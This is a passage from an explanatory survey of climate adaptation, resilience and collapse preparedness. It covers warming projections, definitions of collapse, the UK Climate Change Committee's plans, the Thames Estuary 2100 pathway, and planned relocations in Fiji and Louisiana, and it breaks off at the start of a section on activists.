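# Preparing societies for severe climate change: adaptation, resilience and collapse preparedness, and their political uptake

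## The warming expected and the terms of the debate

Preparing for climate change includes everything a society does to live with the warming it fails to prevent. The measures range from routine ones, such as wider drains, heat plans for hospitals and tougher building codes, to drastic ones, such as moving a village off an eroding coast or storing food in case trade breaks down. Few people who study the subject think a society can do without preparation. They disagree about how bad things will get, but some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people quote different warming figures and use the word "collapse" for different events.

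### How much warming to expect

Climate scientists measure warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The update puts the current rate at 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C, and attributes it to record greenhouse gas emissions and a decline in the airborne particles that cool the planet.

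Single years vary around this trend. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reports in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) that January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C above the baseline. It also describes an El Niño, a periodic release of heat from the Pacific, that has strengthened since August and should reach record strength by December. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) judges the 2015 Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit on an average over several decades, so one hot year does not breach it. That average is 0.13°C below the limit and, at 0.27°C per decade, would reach it in about five years. In its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that rates governments' climate policies, also expects warming to cross the limit around 2030.

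By the same arithmetic, twenty-five more years at today's rate would bring warming to about 2.0°C in 2050, or 1.9 to 2.4°C across the range of rates. This is a rough linear extrapolation, but French planners reached about the same figure with better tools. *The French reference trajectory for climate change adaptation (TRACC)* (Corre, Ribes and colleagues, 2026) describes an official path, based on countries' current commitments, that reaches 1.5°C in 2030, 2°C in 2050 and 3°C in 2100.

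By 2100, governments' choices make a much bigger difference to warming. UNEP's 2026 Emissions Gap Report projects that warming will reach 2.8°C this century if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries also deliver their pledges for the next decade, and 2.1°C if they meet their net-zero targets as well. These figures come from IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), a summary by a research institute whose staff helped write the UN report. Climate Action Tracker's equivalent figures are 2.7, 2.6 and 2.1°C, though the two sets are not fully independent because UNEP used some of the tracker's data. Under current policies, temperatures keep rising after 2100.

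Even the best case is warmer than today. In UNEP's lowest remaining path to 1.5°C, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. IIASA reports that this path requires emissions to fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035, and that current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

Climate Action Tracker's central estimate is 2.7°C of warming, within a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The top of that range deserves more attention from planners than the bottom, because harm tends to grow faster than temperature. If damage rose with the square of warming, a crude assumption, a world at 2.2°C would suffer about a third less damage than one at 2.7°C, while a world at 3.4°C would suffer nearly 60 per cent more. Underestimating warming is also worse than overestimating it. A city that builds for 2.7°C will have built more than it needed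 if warming reaches only 2.2°C, but at 3.4°C its reservoirs, drains and railways may fail together, decades before they were due to be replaced. This is why the EU's scientific advisers want Europe to plan for roughly 3°C and then test those plans against something worse.

### Why 3°C means more on land, and in Europe

Global average warming is lower than the warming on land, where people live and grow crops, because oceans cover about 70 per cent of the planet and warm more slowly. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projected that land would warm by roughly one and a half times as much as the sea surface. At that ratio, a global average of 3°C would mean about 2.6°C over the ocean and 3.9°C over land.

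High latitudes also warm faster than the tropics, according to DRIAS, the French climate projections service. Europe is warming faster than the global average partly because it is land and partly because its northern edge lies in the Arctic, where, as Euronews (2026) describes, melting snow and ice leave a darker surface that reflects less sunlight. Over the past five years, Europe has averaged about 2.4°C above pre-industrial levels, compared with 1.4°C for the globe, according to the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Strengthening Resilience to Climate Change* (2026).

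Projections for 3°C of global warming put Europe's warming at about 4°C, well below the 6°C that its recent rate might suggest. European temperatures have risen by about 0.6°C per decade since the mid-1990s, more than double the global rate, as EU Space's *OBSERVER* reports. Part of that rapid warming came from cleaner air, which let more sunlight through, and this effect cannot be repeated once the haze has cleared. In *Strengthening resilience to climate change*, the advisory board's chair, Edenhofer (2026), shows European land warming by 3.9°C under the emissions pathway closest to current policies. France's High Council on Climate (HCC, 2025) likewise equates 3°C globally with 4°C in mainland France.

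With 4°C of warming, the summer of 2025, France's third hottest on record, would count as fairly cool by the end of the century, according to a press kit from the French ecology ministry (2026). The press kit also projects that mid-altitude mountain snow cover would fall by 60 per cent from its 1990s level, and that the areas at risk of wildfire and of drought would each grow at least three and a half times. Warming will not be even across Europe. Over the last thirty years, the south-east of the continent and the Alps have warmed faster than the west.

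### Mitigation, adaptation, resilience and tipping points

Mitigation means limiting warming by cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. (American emergency managers also use "hazard mitigation" for flood walls and storm shelters, which often causes confusion.) Adaptation means changing how people live, build and govern so that a given amount of warming does less harm. They raise different political problems. Keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air anywhere slightly reduces warming everywhere, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. A sea wall protects the town behind it, and people argue over who pays for it and who is left unprotected.

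Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock and keep or recover what it values. The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change defines climate resilience as the capacity to "cope, recover and transform", but recovering and transforming can conflict. A mayor who rebuilds a flooded street exactly as it was and a mayor who buys out the owners and turns the street into a water meadow can both say they have made the town more resilient.

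A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a self-sustaining way that is hard to reverse. In the Amazon, for example, trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and much of it falls again as rain further inland. When enough forest has gone, rainfall declines and more trees die of drought, which reduces rainfall further. The loss then continues even if logging stops. Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5°C of warming, combined with deforestation, is already a threshold for widespread loss and could push the forest towards savannah. Tipping points are a large part of why people worry about the upper end of the temperature range. However, crossing a threshold in ice, forests or ocean currents does not by itself determine whether a society survives, and many of these changes would take decades or centuries to unfold.

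### Three meanings of collapse

The American archaeologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), defined collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means the number of specialised roles, ranks and layers of administration in a society. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and "established" means that the society had been at that level, or building towards it, for more than a generation or two. The definition does not include deaths or suffering, and Tainter thought some peasants were better off once they no longer had to pay for an empire.

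*Climate Endgame* (2022), by the catastrophic-risk researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues, defines collapse more strictly. It requires political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid, large and enduring loss of capital and of the system's identity, meaning the features that made it recognisably the same society. Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability leadership whose 2018 paper launched the deep adaptation movement, instead described collapse as an "uneven ending" to people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning.

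An invented country can serve as a test case for the three. It has eight million people, and its state has stood for ninety years. A drought and a debt crisis begin at the same time. The government stops paying soldiers and teachers, ministries close, militias tax the provinces, the power grid fails in most towns, and a quarter of the population flees. In the sixth year the factions sign a peace deal. By the tenth year, an elected government is running police, schools and electricity again, within the old borders and under the old constitution.

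| Whose definition | What has to be lost | Must the loss last? | Verdict on the ten-year failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainter | An established level of social and political complexity, within a few decades | Not stated | Collapse |
| Kemp and colleagues | Political unity or a working state, plus capital and identity | Yes | Probably not collapse |
| Bendell | Normal ways of living, for some people sooner than others | Not stated | Collapse for many households; unclear for the country |

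These verdicts need qualifying. Tainter doubted that a modern state could collapse alone, because neighbours and lenders would prop it up or absorb it, so the country fits his definition better than his theory. Kemp and colleagues do not specify how many years count as "enduring", but anyone who thinks a decade is enough would still have to explain how the country lost its identity while keeping its old constitution and borders. Bendell's wording sets no threshold for how many people must lose their normal life or for how long, so it is a poor basis for estimating a probability, though it is a fair description of what a refugee from the third year went through.

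Two people can disagree about whether collapse is likely while expecting the same future, if they define the word differently. A forecaster who gives Kemp's kind of collapse a low probability might still agree that climate change will end normal life for tens of millions of people, and has already ended it for some. In ordinary use, "collapse" suggests something closer to Kemp's sense, a lasting loss of a society's ability to provide food, shelter, security and order.

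### How adaptation became a goal

For the first decade of international climate policy, many campaigners and negotiators regarded adaptation as a distraction or, worse, as surrender. The 1992 UN climate convention committed its members to prepare for adaptation, but its stated objective was to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and the negotiations that followed were mostly about emission targets. Al Gore, then a US senator, called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in *Earth in the Balance* (1992). Opponents of adaptation reasonably feared that voters who believed they could adjust to a warmer world might not pay to prevent one, and the fossil fuel industry had an interest in encouraging that belief.

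Continued warming and pressure from poorer countries, which were suffering from it despite having done little to cause it, gradually weakened this position. At Marrakesh in 2001, these countries won dedicated funds and help with drawing up national plans. In 2007, the Bali conference made adaptation a main subject of negotiation alongside mitigation, finance and technology, and Roger Pielke Jr. and colleagues argued in *Nature* for "lifting the taboo". Governments agreed at Cancún in 2010 to give adaptation the same priority as mitigation, and Gore publicly withdrew his earlier objection in 2013. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included the ability to adapt among its aims, alongside the temperature limits, and set a global goal of greater adaptive capacity, stronger resilience and lower vulnerability. Unlike the temperature limits, the adaptation goal had no numbers attached, so a government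 could claim progress towards it with almost any project.

### Four positions and three disputes

People who agree that societies should adapt to climate change disagree about what they should adapt to. Supporters of planned adaptation want public bodies to choose a level of warming and protect people against it through existing laws, budgets and engineering. Supporters of transformative adaptation argue that existing arrangements put people in harm's way in the first place, and that governments must change land use, ownership and public services and, in some places, move whole communities. Supporters of deep adaptation and related schools of thought, such as French collapsology, believe that collapse is likely, inevitable or already unfolding, and ask how people should live with that. Researchers of global catastrophic risk treat climate change as one of several possible causes of worldwide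 disaster, including nuclear war, pandemics and volcanic eruptions. They would prepare for the failures these disasters have in common, such as the loss of harvests or electricity.

The camps can share members, but they disagree on three questions. The first is how likely climate-driven collapse is, if collapse is defined precisely enough to test. The second is whether preparing for the worst weakens the effort to prevent it, as Gore once feared, or frightens people into cutting emissions. The third is whether the walls, plans, relocations and stockpiles reduce harm, and for whom.

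## Planned adaptation by governments

Supporters of planned adaptation think that existing institutions can do most of the preparation. A water company can build a reservoir, a regulator can let the company charge customers for it, a ministry can change the building code, and a treasury can spread the cost over decades. These institutions need to know what climate to design for, and somebody has to check that they do the work.

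Britain has an unusually complete version of this approach. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to assess climate risks every five years, with advice from an independent body, the Climate Change Committee (CCC). In May 2026 the CCC published the 554-page *A Well-Adapted UK*, its first report devoted to solutions. The committee argues that "taking action today is cheaper than taking action tomorrow" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *CCC*, 2026). Baroness Brown, who chairs the CCC's adaptation committee, says in the CCC's *British way of life under threat from heat, flooding and drought* (2026) that "the solutions already exist, and proven technologies are available now".

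Economic officials treat adaptation mainly as a way of avoiding losses. In a paper on the economics of adaptation, the UK government cites the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, which expects climate change to reduce GDP by 3 to 4 per cent in 2050 and 7 to 8 per cent by 2070 on current policies. Engineers add that Britain will have to replace many of its pipes, substations and school roofs over the next few decades anyway, and that strengthening the replacements at the design stage costs less than refitting them later.

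### How planners draw up a plan

Planners start with a reference warming level, the amount of warming that everyone must design for. Without one, a railway might prepare for 2°C while the power company that supplies it prepares for 1.5°C. The CCC wants the country ready for 2°C by 2050 and wants planners to consider 4°C by 2100. Its wording on 4°C has varied. Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels* (2025) reports that the CCC's advice in October 2025 was to "anticipate" 4°C. *Well-Adapted UK landscapes* (Dowsett, 2026), a set of slides by a CCC official, lists both levels under "We must plan for".

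The choice depends on how long an asset will last. An air conditioner bought in 2030 will have been scrapped by 2050, but a sewer laid in the same year may still be in use in 2100. The committee therefore wants builders of homes, power networks and other long-lived assets to make them adaptable to 4°C later, LBC reported. The CCC expects nearly 3°C by 2100 on current emissions, and 4°C is above the top of Climate Action Tracker's range, so 4°C serves as a stress test. It is also a global figure, unlike the 4°C that French planners use for mainland France.

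The next step is the risk assessment, which combines the hazard (the physical event), exposure (who or what is in its way) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them). For a care home in a heatwave, the hazard is the temperature outside, exposure is the number of residents, and vulnerability depends on their age, their health and whether the bedrooms have blinds. Repeating this across the country gives national estimates. According to Altiorem's *A well-adapted UK*, a summary of the CCC's assessment, heat now kills 1,400 to 3,000 people a year in the UK and could kill 3,000 to 10,000 a year by 2050 without further adaptation.

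Planners then set an objective and list ways to meet it. The CCC, for example, proposes that classrooms should stay between 16 and 25°C by 2050. A school could plant trees, fit blinds, insulate the roof, install air conditioning or change its timetable, and planners can compare these options by cost and by the number of hot classroom hours each prevents.

For measures that can wait, planners set a trigger point, an observable condition (such as a water level) at which work on the next measure must begin. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for design, permission and construction. Finally, somebody has to monitor the indicators and revise the plan, which is why the CCC wants measurable milestones every five years.

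### Planning without agreed probabilities

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, planners weight each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. This works poorly for sea level in 2100, because nobody knows what governments will do about emissions and glaciologists disagree about how fast the ice sheets could break up. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this "deep uncertainty", meaning that the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model.

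In an invented example, a coastal town expects the sea to rise by either 0.4 m or 1 m by 2100, and its planners have four options. They could build a low wall for £50 million, which would protect the town only from the smaller rise, or a high wall for £100 million, which would protect it from both. They could wait until 2050, when they will know which wall the town needs, but floods in the meantime would cost £5 million if the sea is rising slowly and £80 million if it is rising fast. They could also build the low wall now on foundations strong enough for a high one, which would add £10 million, and raise it later for £50 million if necessary.

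The table gives total undiscounted costs in millions of pounds. "Regret" is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the sea level that occurs.

| Choice | Sea rises 0.4 m | Sea rises 1 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the high wall now | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Wait until 2050 | 50 + 5 = 55 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 80 |
| Build a low wall that can be raised | 60 | 60 + 50 = 110 | 10 |

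The raisable wall is not the cheapest choice in either column, but it never costs more than £10 million above the cheapest. It also has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of the 1 m rise is between about 7 and 80 per cent. An engineer who puts that chance at 15 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 70 per cent can therefore agree to build it. This result depends on the stronger foundations being cheap. If they added £50 million instead of £10 million, the town would do at least as well to build the high wall straight away.

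Robust decision making, which Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), applies this reasoning to problems too large to set out in a table. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and population. They look for the conditions common to the failures, change the plan to cope with them, and run it again. Decision-makers can then see which plans do tolerably well across most futures, and what they would have to believe to prefer one plan over another.

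The method does not always support more protection. In 2012 Lempert, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller examined whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen four facilities against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade, and found that doing so was worth serious consideration at only one. The method makes judgements explicit, but people still have to decide which futures to include and what counts as tolerable.

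Adaptation pathways are plans for the order and timing of measures. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, working mainly in the Netherlands, described the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objective. The researchers call this an "adaptation tipping point", which is unrelated to climate tipping points. A wall that copes with up to 0.5 m of sea-level rise lasts 100 years if the sea rises by 5 mm a year and 50 years if it rises by 10 mm. Planners can identify this limit, and the measures that could follow the wall, without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

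They then draw the possible sequences as a diagram much like a metro map. Each line is a measure, and each transfer station is a point where the town can switch to another measure. Some early choices rule out later ones. For example, a housing estate built behind a low wall may occupy the only land on which a wider wall could stand. The planners choose first steps that keep good options open, and monitor the sea to learn when to switch measures.

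In Britain, UK Climate Risk's *Interim Report to the CCC Advisory Group* (2024) likewise favours moving from cost-benefit analysis towards a mix of approaches.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's tidal flood plan, published in 2012, is one of the best-known pathways in use. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, looks after the estuary with landowners and councils. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists 330 km of walls and embankments, nine major barriers and gates, and more than 400 smaller structures. The most famous is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The agency closes the gates against storm tides, so the walls upstream only have to hold back ordinary high tides, while those downstream have to hold back both.

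As the sea rises, more high tides will threaten the upstream walls, so the agency will have to close the Barrier more often. Brand and Haigh explain that engineers would not have enough time for maintenance if closures averaged more than about 50 a year. Higher upstream walls would let the agency leave the gates open on more tides.

Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds that determine the order of work. The table lists them alongside the Environment Agency's current deadlines. The "extreme water level" has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year and is measured in metres above the national height baseline.

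| Measure | Condition that makes it necessary | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3–0.6 m | Extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 |
| Raise some upstream walls by about 0.5 m | Barrier closures average 50 a year | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m | Extreme water level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 |
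| Raise some upstream walls by another 0.5 m | Barrier closures average 50 a year again | 2090 |
| Add a second set of gates, and locks for ships | Higher walls would change the riverside too much | 2120 |

If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings forward the dates for raising defences but doesn't change the planned heights, so a landowner can design a wall today without waiting for a better forecast. The agency is also keeping seven options open for the Barrier, including new sites downstream and marshes that would store floodwater. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until the agency chooses, by 2040, it has to secure land for all the options in a part of England where land is scarce.

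The plan protects some areas more than others. The agency intends to reduce flood risk in central London and to stop it growing along much of the lower estuary. In some outer marshes with few buildings, it will maintain the defences at their present level and accept more flooding. It will also stop closing the Barrier for smaller river floods, which reduces wear on the gates but means communities in west London must find other protection.

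The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and revises the plan every ten. The 2021 review found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated and that defences were deteriorating faster (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*). Under the higher climate scenario, the water could rise by up to 1.15 m by 2100 (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021). In the 2023 update, the agency brought the deadline for upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050 and the decision on the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). In August 2026, it added a summary of the fifteen-year monitoring review to its collection page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023).

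Even the revised dates may be too late. The insurance journalist Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, recounts that senior agency officials told the Financial Times the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They said frequent use is wearing it out. The newspaper also reported that closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the upstream walls are due to be raised. Construction could take up to thirty years, and a trigger helps only if it gives more warning than construction needs. A decision in 2040 would be early enough for a barrier needed by 2070, but one needed by 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 would have required a decision by 2020.

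### What the CCC recommends, and what it would cost

*A Well-Adapted UK* covers 14 systems, from health to telecoms, with more than 100 actions and 39 proposed targets. Its top priorities are cooling, flood protection and water supply. The committee expects that, without adaptation, 92 per cent of homes will be likely to overheat by 2050 and water shortfalls will exceed five billion litres a day. It wants air conditioning and shade in hospitals, care homes and schools, a legal maximum temperature for workplaces, and £1.6–2.2 billion a year for flood defence. It recommends faster leak repairs, more water storage, and early clarity about Flood Re, the scheme that keeps insurance affordable for homes at risk of flooding and is due to end in 2039. It also asks ministers to consider large national food stockpiles.

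The Climate Change Committee estimates that the UK needs to invest around £11 billion a year in adaptation, within a range of £7–22 billion, and explains the figure in its *Well-Adapted UK Adaptation investment analysis* (2026). For most systems, its analysts multiplied the cost of one unit of a measure, such as cooling one building, by the number of units needed to meet the target. They included running and replacement costs, added an allowance for the tendency to underestimate construction costs, and averaged the total over 2025–2059 in 2025 prices. The total is about £380 billion, and the annual figure equals roughly 2 per cent of all UK investment in 2025.

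Cooling accounts for 35 per cent of the money, flood protection for 21 per cent and water for 11 per cent. The cooling estimate is sensitive to how much of the urban area is covered. For homes and offices, the central figure covers the 30 per cent of urban areas where the 2022 heatwave did most harm, while the upper figure covers 70 per cent. If current funding patterns continue, the public sector would fund 36 per cent of the total and the private sector 41 per cent, but it is unclear who would fund the rest.

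The £11 billion that Carbon Brief describes as "extra" is measured against a Britain whose climate was not changing, not against current spending. The CCC did not estimate what Britain already spends on adaptation, and its total includes some existing plans, so the increase on today's budgets could be smaller. However, the analysts could cost only seven of the 14 systems. They left out energy, food security and wastewater, as well as relocation and coastal erosion.

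The committee bases its estimate of benefits on the damage it expects without adaptation, which is 1 to 5 per cent of GDP by 2050 at 2°C of warming, or £60–260 billion a year. No one expects the measures to prevent all of this damage, and some losses lie beyond the limits of adaptation, so comparing the £11 billion cost with the total damage would overstate the benefit. To cover that cost in a mid-century year, the measures would have to prevent about 18 per cent of the damage at the lowest estimate, or 4 per cent at the highest.

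The CCC calculated savings directly for part of the package. It compared the modelled damage under existing measures with the damage after adding a cost-effective set of further measures, putting a money value on heat deaths and lost work. Measures against heat and water scarcity alone could save up to £12 billion a year by the 2050s. Flood resilience measures tend to return about five times their cost. *The cost of adaptation for UK transport and land systems* (Watkiss, 2026) reports positive returns overall for roads and railways, but with strong variation from site to site. The evidence supports spending much more on selected measures, but it does not give one reliable ratio of benefits to costs for the whole programme.

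### Can governments deliver the plans?

Critics of planned adaptation can accept these figures and still doubt that anyone will do the work. MACC Hub's *Adapting to climate change* reports that the CCC's 2025 assessment found England's progress inadequate. In areas with a clear government role, 45 per cent of the investment the committee calls for already has some public commitment, but many of those commitments are unfunded.

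London has the same trouble, despite its wealthy tax base and a plan that other countries admire. The Environment Agency is responsible for only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 flood defences, as Baroness Brown noted in the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021). Landowners, councils and others are responsible for the rest. Rosanes reports that some in the agency doubt it can get enough of them to raise the upstream walls. In *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*, the agency promised a strategy by 2025 to close the gap between government money and projected costs. In 2026 it was still exploring ways to fund a replacement barrier, whose expected cost had risen from £6–9 billion to at least £20 billion.

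Planners reply that weak delivery is a reason to strengthen institutions, since relocation programmes and emergency stockpiles also need competent people to run them. The CCC regards leadership as the main obstacle and wants ministers to adopt measurable targets with deadlines. *CST advice on climate adaptation and resilience*, from the government's science advisers at the Council for Science and Technology, recommends that a steering board help to monitor progress and that the CCC provide an independent assessment. Planners can also point out that the Thames reviews worked as intended, because the agency noticed that conditions were changing and brought its deadlines forward. However, changing a deadline is much easier than raising a wall, and the first deadline for large construction is not until 2040.

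These remedies suit a government that is slow, distracted or under little pressure from voters. They would help less if a government had lost the money or authority to act, perhaps because several disasters had struck at once. The CCC acknowledges that systemic and catastrophic risks could account for a large share of the damage to Britain, but it left them out of its costing because it had little clear evidence about what would work against them.

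## Transformative adaptation and planned relocation

A flood wall keeps the river out of a district but changes nothing else there. If the town's poorest tenants live in the district because rent is cheap on low ground, they will still be there when the river overtops the wall. Supporters of transformative adaptation want governments to address the reasons those tenants live on low ground.

### Two arguments for changing structures

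The British geographer Mark Pelling made the political argument for transformative adaptation in *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2011). Whether heavy rain ruins a family depends on where it can afford to live, whether it owns its house, and whether officials listen to its complaints about the drains. Pelling distinguished three levels of adaptation. "Resilience", in a narrower sense than usual, keeps the existing system working under stress. "Transition" makes fuller use of existing rights, as when tenants force a landlord to make legally required repairs. "Transformation" changes the rights, the laws and the distribution of power. If politics made people vulnerable, a government that only protects existing arrangements also preserves the cause of the harm.

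In *Transformational adaptation when incremental adaptations to climate change are insufficient*, Kates, Travis and Wilbanks (2012) started instead from physical risk and treated poverty as one of several sources of vulnerability. They argued that ordinary measures fall short where a place is exceptionally vulnerable, like a low-lying delta, or where the climate changes so much that even robust places cannot cope. Most adaptation is a little more of what people already do; of 314 adaptations on a US National Research Council list, they noted, all but 16 were already in use somewhere in the country.

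Under one definition, an adaptation is transformational if it is much larger in scale than before, is new to the region, or changes or moves the place itself. Some examples involve no central plan. In the 1980s, farmers in southern Niger stopped clearing the shoots that sprouted from old tree roots in their fields and pruned them into trees, which provided fodder and fuel and sheltered the crops. The practice spread over about five million hectares. The Dutch state did plan its "Room for the River" programme, in which engineers deepened channels, moved levees inland and let some farmland flood instead of raising the levees, as their predecessors would have done.

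Kates and colleagues also describe the "levee effect", in which protection can increase the eventual loss. A levee stops small, frequent floods, so the land behind it gains value and people build on it. When an extreme flood overtops the levee, it destroys far more than it would have before.

### One district walled, rebuilt or moved

In a hypothetical district, 1,000 homes stand on low ground beside a river, and each flood does £40,000 of damage to each one. The council builds a wall, then allows developers to build 2,000 more homes behind it.

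| Stage | Homes | Yearly chance of a flood | Damage per flood | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | £40m | £2m |
| Wall | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | £40m | £0.2m |
| Wall and new homes | 3,000 | 1 in 200 | £120m | £0.6m |
| The same, after more warming | 3,000 | 1 in 40 | £120m | £3m |

The wall is still useful at the last stage, because the river would flood the district even more often without it. But if the council had refused permission for the new homes, average damage after the extra warming would be £1 million a year, which is two-thirds lower. A planning rule to that effect costs almost nothing to write, although the council would have to find somewhere else for 2,000 households to live.

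Rebuilding the district would go further than a wall. The council could turn the lowest streets into a park that can flood, build social housing on higher ground, give tenants secure leases and reopen a clinic. The river would still rise, but fewer people would be in its way and they would recover sooner. Moving the district would remove residents from the river's reach, but it would cost the most and would separate them from their schools, jobs and friends unless the council found a way to move those too. New Zealand's political leaders mostly prefer defences like the wall, according to the University of Auckland's *What do our leaders really mean when they talk about 'adaptation'?* (2025), which describes them as fixed on protecting property and limiting the cost to the state.

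### Planned relocation in Fiji

Few governments have written rules for moving whole communities. Fiji's are among the most comprehensive, according to PreventionWeb's *Standard Operating Procedures for planned relocation*. In the country's best-known relocation, in 2014, the roughly 150 people of Vunidogoloa moved from a flooding shoreline to a site about two kilometres inland.

The government published guidelines in 2018 that made relocation a state-led process, and in 2023 it added procedures for officials to follow, from assessment and consultation through to construction. According to AP-PLAT, an Asia-Pacific adaptation information service, a dedicated trust fund helps pay for preparing the site, building infrastructure and supporting households.

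Officials run the process, but the procedures require informed community consent for all important decisions at each stage, according to Prime Minister Sitiveni Rabuka (FBC News, *Cabinet endorses SOP for relocation*, 2023). He gave the example of people who refuse to leave because their burial ground is beside the village. Land law also limits where villages can move, because indigenous clans own most of Fiji's land in common and cannot sell it. A village with higher ground of its own, as Vunidogoloa had, can move much more easily than one that must ask a neighbouring clan for land.

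By April 2023 Fiji had moved six communities, according to the Fijian Government's *DPM MANOA KAMIKAMICA'S SPEECH AT THE LAUNCH OF FIJI'S STANDARD OPERATING PROCEDURE* (2023). Another 42 villages still had to be relocated, according to Kumar's *Standard Operating Procedure launched to relocate 42 villages affected by climate change* (2023). The first six moves took about nine years, and at that pace 42 more would take over sixty. The government hopes the new procedures will make later moves more effective, and officials have used the shortcomings of earlier ones as training material. Villages near the end of the list will still need some other protection while they wait.

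### Isle de Jean Charles

Isle de Jean Charles is a shrinking strip of land in the marshes of southern Louisiana, and most of its residents belonged to the Jean Charles Choctaw Nation. A speaker in the Migration Policy Institute's *Precedent or Cautionary Tale?* recounts that in 2002 the US Army Corps of Engineers left the island outside a planned hurricane levee after a cost-benefit analysis. The tribe's chief at the time worked out a plan for residents to move together and reunite with members whom storms had already driven away.

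In 2016, the US housing department awarded Louisiana $92.6 million for several resilience projects, including $48.3 million for the island's resettlement, according to the State of Louisiana's *Substantial Amendment No. 8* (2025). After consulting residents, a land trust acting for the state bought 515 acres of higher ground about 40 miles north. Associated Press (2021) put the price at $11.7 million. The state offered new houses to people who lived on the island or had left since Hurricane Isaac in 2012, and free building lots to those who had left earlier. Participation was voluntary, as the Louisiana Office of Community Development's *Isle de Jean Charles Resettlement* stresses.

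The Washington Times (2021) reported that the state planned homes for 37 of the island's 40 households. The first families moved in August 2022, six years after the grant and 20 years after the levee decision. The grant works out to about $1.3 million for each of the 37 households, although it also had to pay for the land and the lots for residents who had left earlier.

Many of those who moved are unhappy with the result. DeSmog's *Isle de Jean Charles Community Members Moved into the First Federally Funded* (2022) reported standing water under a new house on the day its owner signed for it. Jones and Simon (2025) reported leaking doorways, broken appliances and flooded yards in *As millions face climate relocation, the nation's first attempt sparks warnings*, an investigation for the news organisation Floodlight. Chief Deme Naquin told them that the tribe had expected to own and run the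 new settlement, and that officials pushed it aside once the money came through. Baurick, a Louisiana journalist who obtained hundreds of internal emails, found officials dismissive of the tribe's concerns. The state had also barred participants from living on or improving their island properties because the island was unsafe, while spending millions on the access road, docks and fishing facilities there.

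State officials see it differently. In their 2021 planning report, they promised residents self-determination, and they told The Washington Times that they had never presented the project as a model. Pat Forbes, who ran it, acknowledged difficulties to the Center for Public Integrity but defended the outcome. The project succeeded in offering nearly every remaining household a way to leave land being lost to the sea, but it did much less to keep the tribe together, which was why the tribe had wanted to move. Each household could accept or refuse a house, but the tribe had no veto over the site, the builder or the rules on who could come.

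### Austerity and public services

Relocation is for people whose land itself is unsafe. In most places, people are vulnerable for more ordinary reasons, such as a blocked drain, an understaffed clinic or the closure of a library where they used to escape the heat. In *Adaptation as a catalyst for social change*, an essay in *PLOS Climate*, Adams, Gini, Dawson and colleagues (2026) blame much of this on austerity, meaning sustained cuts to public spending. They argue that governments are paying ever more to preserve the status quo as hazards worsen, while cutting the services that help people withstand those hazards. They therefore argue that adaptation should include investment in people's wellbeing and give more political voice to communities that now have little.

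The mechanism is plausible. An old person in a heatwave is safer if a care worker still visits, whatever the quality of the building. Adams and colleagues also say that this kind of adaptation would be more cost-effective, which is harder to establish. A clinic is useful whatever the weather, so comparing it with a flood wall requires deciding how much of its benefit to credit to adaptation. A finance minister could also object that restoring services is itself expensive. The essay is best read as a case for counting service cuts as a climate risk, which most national plans could do without settling how much a state should spend.

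### SAFER and the People's Emergency Briefing

Ideas like these have had few organised supporters, and the political scientist de Moor (2020) cites the view that transformational adaptation is "an idea without an agent". In *Postapocalyptic environmentalism*, de Moor interviewed 46 people in five European cities to learn whether climate activists who thought catastrophe unavoidable were turning to transformational adaptation. Most still campaigned for emissions cuts and treated their expectations of catastrophe as something to cope with emotionally.

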